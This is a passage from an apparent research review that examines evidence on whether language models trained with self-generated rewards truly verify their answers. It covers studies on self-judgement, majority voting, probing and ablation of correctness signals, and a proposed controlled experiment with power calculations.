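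Majority voting didn't fix the poor selection on these problems, where the samples gave many different answers. If the model chose better than the vote, that would be some evidence that it used information beyond the vote, although it could also choose well by favouring complete or tidy solutions. In earlier work, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* compared several open and commercial models and found that they weren't reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing an answer.

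### Training to solve and training to check

If checking is a separate skill from solving, training one might leave the other unchanged. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three Qwen2.5-Instruct models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each model to solve the DAPO maths problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. Both kinds of training used GRPO for 1,000 steps.

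Chen's team dropped problems from the judging data if every sampled answer was wrong. They also gave each batch equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that accepting every solution would earn only half the rewards. The table shows how well each copy judged solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and its average score when solving six sets of maths problems.

| Model | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
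|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that learning to solve doesn't reliably improve checking. They make the stronger claim that it doesn't improve checking. That fits the two smaller models, but training the 7B model to solve raised its judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training it to check.

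More surprisingly, copies trained only to judge ended up solving about as well as copies trained to solve, and with shorter answers. The 7B model trained to judge used an average of 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for the one trained to solve, but it did worse on AIME 2025, scoring 11.7% compared with 18.1%. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, slightly better than training to solve alone.

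Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned to notice when a solution was going wrong. But training on verdicts could also teach a model to write shorter and more complete answers, and the experiment had no control to separate these explanations. Training another copy on shuffled correctness labels would show how much of the improvement in solving came from learning what makes an answer right.

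The labels also limit what we can conclude about self-reward from the experiment. They came from comparing each solution with the known answer, so the model learned to check under outside supervision. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also depends on labels. It takes a self-score from the probability that the model gives to a particular unused token right after its solution, and trains that score to match the true reward. Both methods can train a model to judge its own answers usefully, but neither shows that the model could do so before it was given labels.

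In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), the relationship between solving and judging depended on what the judge read. The study trained versions of Qwen3-4B on maths, coding, science, instruction following or tool use, then combined these skills in several ways. Each version judged its own work twice, once from the final answer alone and once from the full reasoning. Models that were better at solving tended to be better at judging from the final answer (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging from the full reasoning (−0.53).

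With nine models, a correlation would need to be about 0.67 in size to be significant at the 5% level. The negative correlation also depends heavily on one model, the one trained on all five domains at once, whose average score for judging full reasoning fell from 83.3 before reinforcement learning to 58.1 after it. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of only about −0.35. That model did get worse at judging full reasoning as its solving improved, but it isn't clear that this usually happens.

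The positive correlation may not reflect checking at all. If the judging score is plain accuracy, it has the same weakness as in the Countdown experiment, because it rises with solving ability even if the judge accepts every answer. The model trained to follow instructions satisfied 90.9% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of that skill, but scored 87.4 when judging its final answers. If that score is plain accuracy, the model would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

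Reading the reasoning helped the model judge answers in some subjects and hurt in others. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 91.8 on AIME 2024 when it judged from the full reasoning and 72.9 when it judged from the answer alone. On IFEval, it scored 72.3 with the reasoning and 81.6 without it. According to the paper, the IFEval score was lower with the reasoning because the reasoning often states a plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and the judge gives credit for the plan without noticing that the output doesn't follow it.

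### Solving the problem again

A model can judge an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results, but this is closer to casting another vote than to checking the answer. If the model produces an answer 30% of the time, a judge that solves the problem afresh will accept that answer about 30% of the time. The theory section showed that a judge that accepts each answer about as often as the model produces it only sharpens the model's existing distribution of answers.

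A judge that checks answers by re-solving the question still has a positive generation–verification gap. In the theory section's 100-question test, with answer shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, filtering by re-solving raises accuracy from 50% to about 66% on the 60 questions where the most common answer is right, and lowers it from 30% to about 24% on the other 40. Overall accuracy rises by about 7 points. A positive gap therefore doesn't show that a reward meets the criterion of carrying information beyond the model's existing preferences.

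Models that judge answers seem to re-solve the problem at least some of the time. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible. Judges accepted right answers less often on harder problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones had no clear relation to difficulty. Zhou's team examined the judges' reasoning and traced the rejections of right answers to mistakes the judges made in solving the problem themselves. Judging ability was most closely related to solving ability on problems of medium difficulty.

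The most direct control is to include vote share in the analysis. On problems with one right answer, researchers can list the different answers a model gave and estimate the chance that answer *a* is the right one:

$$P(a \text{ is right}) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta v_a + h(s_a) + \gamma p_a\big)}{\sum_b \exp\!\big(\beta v_b + h(s_b) + \gamma p_b\big)}.$$

Here $v_a$ is how often the judge accepts answer *a*, $s_a$ is the answer's vote share, *h* is a flexible curve, and $p_a$ is the average log-probability of the responses that end in *a*. The sum runs over all the answers to the same problem, so the problem's difficulty cancels out and the other answers' vote shares also count. If β is clearly above zero, the verdicts add information beyond the vote and the model's confidence.

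Each distinct answer should count once per problem, however many times the model gives it. Counting 50 copies of the same wrong answer as 50 separate tests would make the result look far more certain than it is.

The vote shares also have to be precise. With eight samples, the estimated share of an answer whose true share is 30% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A judge that merely re-solves the problem can then pass the test, because its verdicts act as extra votes and correct some of that error. With 128 samples, the standard error is about four points, so there is much less error to correct. Researchers could also use the judge's computing budget for extra samples and see whether a larger vote does just as well.

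Chen and colleagues came close to this control when they combined majority voting with the model's own verdicts. Adding the untrained 1.5B model's verdicts to its vote barely changed accuracy on MATH500 (52.2% to 52.4%) and lowered it on Minerva, another set of maths problems, from 14.3% to 10.7%. After the model had been trained with labels to check answers, its verdicts raised MATH500 accuracy only slightly, from 55.2% to 56.4% (six problems), and left Minerva unchanged.

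### Preference for likely or familiar answers

A judge may also favour an answer because it resembles text the judge would generate. Researchers usually measure this resemblance with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The log-probability term in the formula above controls for this effect.

Controlling for familiarity doesn't always remove the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) grouped outputs by how predictable they were to each judge. Even among the most predictable quarter, the self-preference ratio, which is 1 when there is no bias, was 1.48 on coding problems, though only 1.03 on health questions. Judges also showed more self-preference for outputs they identified as their own. A judge can therefore favour its own work for reasons other than how predictable it is.

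A model may seem to prefer its own answers only because it judges hard problems poorly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a control for this. It measures how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer, then substitutes a wrong answer to the same problem from another model of similar ability and measures how often the judge prefers that one. Only the excess preference for its own answer counts as bias. Because both comparisons use the same problem, errors caused by its difficulty aren't mistaken for bias.

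A further test is to have models check each other's answers as well as their own. When Lu and colleagues did this, models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of models from unrelated families. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or related models had written. This is a serious weakness in a self-reward, because its main job is to catch the model's own errors.

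But how well a model detects errors depends as much on which model wrote the answers as on which model judges them. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' errors were harder to detect than weak models' errors, so a strong model that checks its own answers faces harder cases. Swapping the judge can help separate this effect from self-preference. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for marking the individual steps of difficult proofs and solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of other models. GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, so part of the explanation is probably that Gemini's errors were hard to spot.

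A better comparison would have several judges of similar ability grade the same set of answers, which only one of them wrote. If that judge accepts more of the wrong answers than the others do, the excess is due to its having written them.

A small gap can also mean that the model already checked its work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model can write such phrases without checking anything, but Lu and colleagues suggest that models that check while solving gain little from another check afterwards. This could explain why they found almost no self-verification gain in recent reasoning models, while Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew with scale in older ones.

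### Surface cues

Yang and colleagues rejected a score that grows with length because wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones. A judge could therefore do better than chance by accepting short solutions. It could also reject answers that stop halfway, repeat themselves or lack a boxed final answer, which are easy to detect without following the mathematics. Adding length and format to the statistical model controls for known cues, but not for any that researchers haven't thought of.

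Hiding the question is a broader control. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the problem statement and found that the scores of leading reward models barely changed. The scores changed much more when they altered the numbers in a solution or disrupted the order of its reasoning. These were separately trained reward models, so the result may not carry over to a language model that judges its own work, but the same test is easy to run on such a model.

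The result needs careful interpretation because a solution usually restates much of the question. A judge that hasn't seen the original problem can still detect real errors, such as a contradiction or an arithmetic slip, but it can't detect when a sound solution answers the wrong problem.

Changing the question is more informative than hiding it. Suppose a solution correctly finds the area of a 6 by 8 rectangle, and the researchers change the question to 6 by 9. The solution's length, style and internal consistency are unchanged, but it is now wrong. A judge that compares the answer with the question should reject it, while one that relies on surface cues will still accept it. A judge that re-solves the problem will also reject it, so this test needs the vote-share control as well.

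### Planted errors

Researchers can also insert an error into a solution themselves, which gives them two texts that differ only in one known place. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 put mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue. The model trained to check reached the right answer more often than either the untrained model or the one trained to solve.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models' ability to correct an error depends on who seems to have made it, by planting the same error either in the model's own output or in text from an outside source. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduced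 the blind spot by 89.3%.

The models could evidently correct many of these errors, but whether they did depended on how the text was presented to them. A self-judge that is given a "proposed answer" in a new prompt may check it more thoroughly than one that continues from its own solution. A test of the judge is therefore relevant to training only if it uses the same prompt that is used to compute the reward.

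How researchers plant the errors can also decide the result. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* began with a preregistered test of whether Qwen2.5-1.5B could recognize valid reasoning on 51 AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. It couldn't, by any of the registered criteria. Further tests, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, compared how probable each model found the final answer after sound reasoning and after corrupted reasoning. There was almost no difference, and this was at first taken for a general limit on what models can discriminate.

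A reviewer noticed that the corrupted versions still showed the original final answer, so a model could copy it and give it a high probability however the reasoning was changed. Four new tests partly overturned the conclusion. Models were sensitive to the content of the reasoning at every size the paper confirmed, and instruction-tuned models were about five times better than base models at giving different yes/no verdicts. On every problem, the model also assigned a lower probability to the text where the planted error occurred. The registered test on unsolved problems still failed.

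If an outside model or a program plants an error in a solution, the text may look unlike anything the judge would write, and the judge could reject it for that reason alone. The errors that matter in self-rewarded training are the ones the model is likely to write itself. Researchers can make planted errors more like these by taking a wrong step from another of the model's own samples and rewriting the later steps to follow from it.

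### A good judge and an unexplained gain

Even if a judge passes all these tests, its verdicts may explain little of what training achieves. In the clearest example, Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K answers that the models themselves had accepted. If training only taught a model to reproduce its accepted answers, its accuracy after one round should be about its original accuracy plus the gap. The 7B and 14B models scored higher than that.

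The extra gain came from better formatting. Before training, a lenient program that looked for the answer anywhere in the text gave higher scores than a strict one that required the specified format. After one round, the difference had disappeared. These models had a real gap, and training did raise their scores, but the verdicts didn't account for all of the rise. Even a gain that matched the gap wouldn't have shown that the verdicts caused it, since better formatting can produce a gain of any size.

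The same weights solve and judge, so the judge also changes during training. In Song's experiment the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Researchers can find out why by repeating the measurement on new answers and on a stored set from the model before training. If the judge can still tell right from wrong in the stored set, it has kept its skill and the new answers differ less in quality. If it fails on both sets, the judge has probably got worse.

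If a model verifies answers well before training, its verdicts contain useful information, but training may not use it. Testing whether it does requires a training run with shuffled verdicts. If the real verdicts produce no more improvement than the shuffled ones, the model's skill at verifying made no measurable contribution, however well it scored beforehand.

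## Evidence from inside the model

Training with shuffled verdicts can show whether the real verdicts helped, but not which of the model's internal components the gain depends on. If the gain comes from checking, the model should contain a signal of whether an answer is right, and the reward should depend on that signal. A gain from recall or formatting should depend on other components.

Researchers look for these components with three main tools. Probing trains a simple classifier on the model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token) to predict something, such as whether an answer is right. Path patching copies activations from one run into another to see which of them change the output. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features that people can often interpret, with only a few active at once.

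To test whether the reward depended on a signal, researchers also have to disrupt the signal while the model is judging, then train on the resulting verdicts. Disabling the signal only after training could miss its effect. If the judge rewarded right answers, the updates stored the improvement in the weights that produce answers, so the model could keep it without the signal.

### Layers that may carry memorized answers

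*Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces recalled answers to particular layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers patched activations from a version trained on spurious rewards into the original model, one layer at a time. Patching the feed-forward parts, which are thought to store much of a model's knowledge, recovered more accuracy than patching the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18–20 trigger retrieval of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to it.

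They then put the original feed-forward weights back into layers 18–20 of the trained model and tested it on questions whose answers had gone from wrong to right. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on Minerva. It stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench, which is newer.

This fits the recall explanation, but their choice of questions weakens the evidence. They treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, although better formatting or luck could also explain the change. The original model already got 78% of the MATH-500 group right in this test, so training had added only 20 points, and the reset removed 12 of them. On LiveMathBench, the questions answered correctly both before and after training were the more sensitive ones, which is hard to explain if these layers handle only memorized answers.

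In a later, more selective test, the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons only on prompts that a probe at layer 19 flagged as apparently memorized. The probe flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, but none of 30 questions from AIME 2025 or 100 from LiveMathBench. The intervention turned 19 of the 128 answers wrong. All 128 had been right beforehand, so accuracy could only fall. Disturbing 50 random neurons instead would show how much of the drop was specific to recall.

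The most useful result for judging self-rewards is that the model improved on the same LiveMathBench questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so the improvement didn't depend on the reward being informative. The researchers suggest that training standardized the model's solutions and brought out existing skills. The same comparison could test a self-reward by checking whether it improves the model on questions where random rewards don't. Some overlap is inevitable because nearly any training will improve the model on questions it almost gets right, so the comparison should match questions by their starting solve rate.

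### Features that changed during training

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from format. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward for correct answers inside required tags. They then fitted one sparse autoencoder to activations from throughout training, so that each feature kept the same meaning.

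The features that grew most were active on paragraph breaks, arithmetic operators and the edges of formulas. Features for the objects and units in a problem weakened. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 of 600 steps.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activations, without changing its weights. In the table, strict accuracy counts only correct answers in the required format, and lenient accuracy counts correct answers in any format.

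| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Untrained, features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Trained | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of answers in the required format. If only that share had changed, the product would have risen from 2.5% to 14.7%. The trained model reached 16.4%, so by this estimate format accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gain. Du and colleagues say that adding the features recovers around 80% of the gain, but in this test the altered model did slightly better than the trained one.

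Longer training had a larger effect on lenient accuracy, which rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps. The paper calls this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Some of the gain could still come from formatting, because the lenient program takes the last number in a response when it finds no tag or box, so it marks a correct answer wrong if the model writes another number after it.

Another analysis covered 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 samples, and 23.5% of its samples were right on average. Training evidently didn't need to create new solutions to these problems. Checking may still have played a role, since it can also work by making existing right answers more common.

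One group of features seemed to support reasoning. Removing it from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of format features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. In one GSM8K example, the model without the reasoning features kept its step-by-step layout but got the numbers wrong. This suggests that the features help the model calculate, but it doesn't show that they help it check its answers. The untrained model may also need them just as much, so testing whether they explain the gain from training would require removing them from both models and comparing the drops in accuracy.

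### A few decisions that carry most of a gain

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) changed a model's output tokens rather than its activations. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained on true answers, using 120 AIME problems. At every step, both models read the same partial solution, and the base model wrote the next token if the two models' top choices matched. At the roughly 4% of positions where they differed, the trained model's choice replaced the base model's.

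| Method | Pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same start, untrained model's top choice where the two differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's choice where the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

One opening word therefore recovered about a third of the gain, before there was anything to check. The later choices added another 5.2 points. Some of them looked like checking, as when "Wait" introduced a reminder not to count something twice. But opening words, pause words and the prefix "Re" made up only 2.6% of the replacements in the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined. Forcing the untrained model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its accuracy to 4.5%, so the words alone don't help. An experiment on output tokens can't show whether the trained model chooses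 a better word because it has detected an error or because it has learned a better habit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening directly by sampling from the untrained model with each response's probability raised to the fourth power. This matches the theory section's formula with β = 1/3. On MATH-500, the sampling recovered about 18% of the gain from training, and on AIME it gave no consistent improvement.

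But sharpening whole responses is different from sharpening final answers. The untrained model's majority vote over 16 samples was right on 20 of the 120 AIME problems, or 16.7%, so always giving the majority answer would recover about 70% of the gain. The failure of power sampling is therefore weak evidence against an explanation based on majority votes.

### Reading a correctness signal

The most direct way to look for verification is to find a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's confidence does. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations at the end of each solution. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe gave a wrong solution a higher error score than a right one 95% of the time. The same comparison was correct 82% of the time using agreement among five samples and 68% using the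 probability of the text.

These figures compare solutions to different problems, so the probe could score well just by recognizing hard problems. Yuan and colleagues checked this on problems with both right and wrong solutions, and the wrong ones did get higher error scores on average. But the difference was much smaller than the headline figure suggests, and for a distilled reasoning model it disappeared. Using the probe to choose one of 12 solutions shows how little it helped:

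| Method of choosing | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 72% |
| Probe | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Always right when possible | 88% | 91% |

Under GRPO, this probe would probably be a worse reward than the vote, much like the previous section's judge that only recognized easy problems.

The probe also scored 79% after only the first step of a solution, while a classifier that read the text of that step scored 59%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models conceal awareness of their errors. A simpler explanation is that the activations reflect the whole question, including its difficulty, while the text of one step may not.

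They then tried to use the signal to correct the model's reasoning. If *h* is an activation and ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the intervention was

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Setting α to 1 removes the signal along that direction. Accuracy barely changed, from 53% to 55% in the 3B model and from 60% to 61% in the 7B model. Copying activations from right solutions into wrong ones didn't improve accuracy, and some versions reduced it to zero. The drop to zero is hard to interpret, because an intervention that breaks the model's output can't show whether the model normally uses the signal.

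Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. A reward only has to measure, so a signal that can't repair a solution might still be good enough to train on, but they didn't test training on the probe's output. *Right Makes Might* (2026) describes earlier work in which a linear probe predicted rewards nearly as well as a full reward model. But a probe learns from labelled answers, so even successful training on its output wouldn't show that the model's own verdicts are based on the same information.

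Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a similar gap between reading a signal and using it. They trained a very small model from scratch on a version of Countdown that writes out each dead end and each return to an earlier state. By the end of a solution, a probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with a score of about 94%. Pushing activations in the "correct" direction didn't reliably help. In one of the better results, it fixed five answers out of 256 and spoiled three. *COMPASS* (2026) reports more positive evidence that a few attention heads carry a correctness direction to the output, while many others merely encode it. It counts a head as causal if intervening on it changes the model's answer, but intervening on a head that helps with solving and not with checking could also change the answer.

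### Switching off the check

Interventions have worked better on verdicts than on solutions. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with rewards for correct answers and proper format. The trained model tries one calculation after another and marks each either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number.

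A probe could predict which mark would come next with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model accept a wrong calculation or reject a right one, so this signal affects the verdict. Lee and colleagues also found that 33 of the 576 attention heads attended back to the target number when a calculation reached it. On 300 problems that the model had solved and marked correctly, switching off these heads made it reject nearly every right solution and keep searching. Switching off three of them had almost the same effect.

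The 33 heads played a similar role in the untrained model when it was given five worked examples. The smaller set of three had less effect there. Lee and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a checking mechanism that already existed. If so, training brought out the skill of verification itself. The gain may therefore involve checking even if the skill existed before training.

This is the clearest case of researchers disabling an internal check, but its scope is narrow. Comparing a result with a number in the prompt is much easier than checking a proof, and the model may use different components for other tasks. The experiment also didn't test how much of the training gain depended on these heads.

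### Removing the signal from a self-reward

None of these studies examined a model trained on its own rewards. Most used true or spurious rewards, and the probing studies mainly used existing models. I found no experiment that removes a correctness signal from a model that judges its own answers and then measures whether the training gain disappears.

Switching off the attention heads that Lee and colleagues identified during judging would be a poor way to run that experiment. If the judge then rejected every answer, GRPO would have nothing to learn from, and the gain would disappear even if the original verdicts had carried no information about correctness.

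Swapping the signal between answers avoids this problem. Researchers would first find a direction ŵ that separates right answers from wrong ones to the same problem, after controlling for vote share and confidence. When the model judges answer *i*, they would replace its signal with the one from a randomly chosen answer *j* to the same problem:

$$h_i' = h_i - (h_i\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w} + (h_j\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

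Swapping activations between answers along the correctness direction keeps the signal's usual range of values but breaks its link to the answer being judged. The swap should apply only while the model is judging, not while it writes solutions. A control run would swap activations along a random direction and change them by a similar amount. If the judge accepts about as many answers as before but the gain from training falls well below the control's, the reward probably depended on the correctness signal.

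A gain that survives after the judge is altered would be harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues found several different sets of heads that could disable checking when turned off, so other parts of a model may carry the same information. Researchers would have to confirm that the altered judge could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones before attributing the gain to recall or format.

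## One experiment that combines the tests

None of the studies described so far compares a model trained on its own verdicts with both a majority vote and a matched random control on problems where the vote is wrong. The experiment proposed below would make that comparison. It reuses parts of published designs, but nobody has run it, so its numbers are planning assumptions.

### Six arms

| Arm | What the model trains on | What the arm shows |
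|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | How much scores change by chance |
| Shuffled self-reward | Its own verdicts, dealt out at random among the answers to each problem | The gain that doesn't depend on which answers earn the reward |
| Majority vote | Agreement with its most common answer | The gain from sharpening |
| Self-judgement | Its "yes" or "no" on each answer | The effect under test |
| Ground truth | The answer key | The gain from a judge that makes no mistakes |
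| Distillation | Correct solutions by a stronger model | Whether the model can learn these problems at all |

This experiment adds self-judgement and a teacher to Gao's four-arm decomposition, and replaces the coin toss with shuffled verdicts. All trained arms start from the same weights and train on the same problems in the same order for the same number of updates. Zhang (2026) followed the same principle with small coding models in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, where two arms shared their tasks, seeds and settings and differed only in the set of tests that decided the reward.

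A workable size is 1,024 training problems and 200 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 answers per problem. In the shuffled arm, each problem gets as many rewards as it did in the paired self-judgement run, but they go to randomly chosen answers. Judging takes computation that voting doesn't. If a verdict uses half as many tokens as an answer, the vote arm can match the computation used for judging by generating eight extra answers per problem, which count in the vote but not in the training.

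The number of updates should be fixed in advance, because a reward can look good while the model is failing. In one majority-vote run by Xu and colleagues, the votes became more unanimous and more accurate (77.9% to 85.1%) between the first and second rounds, while the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

Output length is the hardest thing to hold equal because a reward can change it. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on a teacher's long solutions and tested it with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the share of unfinished answers rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. By the end, the model seemed to solve fewer problems than it had before training. Among finished answers, however, accuracy had risen from 65.6% to 84.5%. This comparison is also imperfect, because the model may be more likely to finish its answers to easier problems.

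Researchers could choose teacher solutions about as long as the model's own and set a length limit that few responses reach in a pilot. They could then rescore the stored responses at several shorter limits, counting a response as correct only if it gives the right answer within the limit. Rescoring needs no new samples and shows whether an arm's advantage depends on writing more.

### Fresh problems in three groups

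Knights and Knaves puzzles suit the main test well because a program can generate new ones that each have a single right answer. A puzzle with six people has 64 possible answers. A model that guesses evenly among them, 64 times per puzzle, will be right at least four times on only about 2% of puzzles.

The untrained model answers each candidate puzzle 64 times, and researchers sort the puzzles by the results:

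- **Right favourite:** the most common answer is right. The test uses 300 of these.
- **Wrong favourite:** the most common answer is wrong, but at least four of the 64 are right. The test uses 600.
- **Unsolved:** none of the 64 answers is right. The test uses 100.

The experiment leaves out puzzles where the most common answer is wrong and only one to three answers are right, because too many of those right answers could be guesses. The starting scores then come from new samples. Some puzzles will still land in the wrong group by chance, but all the arms use the same puzzles, so these errors make the groups less pure without favouring any arm.

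None of the test puzzles appear in training. Scores on the training puzzles would be hard to interpret for the ground-truth and distillation arms, which have already used the answers. They are still worth reporting for the vote and self-judgement arms, because theory predicts opposite effects on these puzzles when the favourite answer is wrong.

The experiment needs at least two model families, including one whose most common answer is usually wrong on these puzzles. Researchers should measure this rather than infer it from a model's reputation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is strong at maths but started far behind Gemma 3 12B on Qi and colleagues' logic puzzles. A second test set of newly written maths problems would show whether a result extends to answers that are harder to check.

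### Outcomes

The primary outcome is the average solve rate on the 600 wrong-favourite puzzles after training. Self-judgement has to beat both the majority vote and the shuffled reward. Both comparisons are needed because the vote can make a model worse when it is usually wrong, so that even a useless judge would look good by comparison, and because sharpening alone could beat the shuffled reward.

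There are three secondary outcomes:

- **Ranking within a problem:** how often the judge prefers a right answer to the favourite wrong one, measured several times during training. Researchers should use both new answers and a stored set from the untrained model, with the controls for vote share, length and format described earlier.
- **Problems lost:** how many puzzles the model solves significantly less often than before.
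- **Problems newly solved:** how many of the unsolved puzzles it starts to solve, using 128 samples and a pooled frozen baseline.

The experiment should separately count the problems that the model solves less often after training, because average accuracy can hide these losses. Xu and colleagues compared 20 pairs of evaluations with the model's weights frozen, and none of the 1,163 problems had a solve rate that changed by more than 23.4 points. When the model was trained on its own correct solutions, average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but the solve rate fell by more than 23.4 points on 58 problems that it used to solve.

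The frozen arm needs many evaluations to make these counts reliable. The proposal uses 11 because, in the same study, the estimated rate of false expansions settled to within two percentage points only after nine.

### How many training runs

Each pair consists of one self-judgement run and one comparison run with the same seed. The unit of analysis is the difference between them, averaged over all 600 puzzles. If these differences have a standard deviation σ and the true advantage is δ, a test at the 5% level with 90% power needs roughly

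$$S \approx \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} + 2$$

pairs, where the added 2 allows for estimating σ from few runs. The power is 90% because self-judgement has to win two comparisons. If each has a 10% chance of missing a real advantage, the chance of missing at least one is no more than 20%.

Choosing σ is difficult because it varies between experiments. In Zhang's experiment, five pairs of runs gave a 90% interval of −0.61 to 1.00 points for the difference between arms, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.84. Xu and colleagues found much more variation on problems of medium difficulty. Training on true answers raised accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points over three seeds, while training on majority votes changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0. The differences between arms, paired by seed, have a standard deviation of about 3.8.

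| Standard deviation of the difference | Pairs for a 3-point advantage | Pairs for a 5-point advantage | Pairs for a 10-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 points (from Zhang) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.8 points (from Xu and colleagues) | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 points (planning value) | 32 | 13 | 5 |

The proposal assumes a standard deviation of 5 points and needs **13 seeds per arm** to detect a 5-point advantage. If the model solves these puzzles 20% of the time, that advantage would mean a quarter more right answers. The assumed standard deviation is higher than both estimates because those cover all kinds of problems, and results on wrong-favourite problems may vary more.

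It's also a cautious choice because three pairs give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. If the differences are roughly normal, the 95% interval around the 3.8 runs from about 2 to 24 points. After the first six pairs, the experimenters should recalculate σ without looking at which arm is ahead, and add seeds if necessary, up to a limit set in advance.

More samples per puzzle can't replace these runs. With N puzzles, k samples of each and an average sampling variance of v per answer, the standard error of the advantage is about

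$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{2v}{S\,N\,k}}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. With 13 pairs of runs, 600 puzzles and a solve rate of about 20%, the standard error is 1.39 points at both 32 and 1,024 samples per puzzle. With a single pair, it would be 5 points regardless of the number of samples, and the researchers could not estimate it. For the primary outcome alone, eight samples per puzzle would be almost as good as 32.

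Resampling the problems from a single run can't reveal this variation either. Xu and colleagues resampled the problems for the one majority-vote run that gained more problems than it lost, and estimated its ratio of losses to gains at between 0.46 and 0.79. The other two seeds, scored on a subset of the same problems, had ratios of 1.53 and 1.33.

The number of puzzles matters too, because extra seeds can't correct for an unusual set of puzzles. If the advantage varies between puzzles with a standard deviation of 25 points, sampling 600 puzzles adds a standard error of about 1 point to the estimated advantage on new puzzles, compared with more than 3 points for 60 puzzles.

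### Reading the results

In the table, one arm beats another if the 95% interval for their difference is entirely above zero. Two arms tie if the 90% interval is entirely between −5 and +5 points. Any other result is inconclusive. With 13 pairs and the planning value for σ, two equally good arms would tie about nine times in ten.

| Result on wrong-favourite puzzles | Reading |
|---|---|
| Self-judgement beats the vote and the shuffled reward, and the judge ranks right answers above the favourite | Self-verification contributed to the gain |
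| Self-judgement ties with the vote, and both beat the shuffled reward | It matters which answers earn the reward, but the verdicts add no measurable gain beyond the vote |
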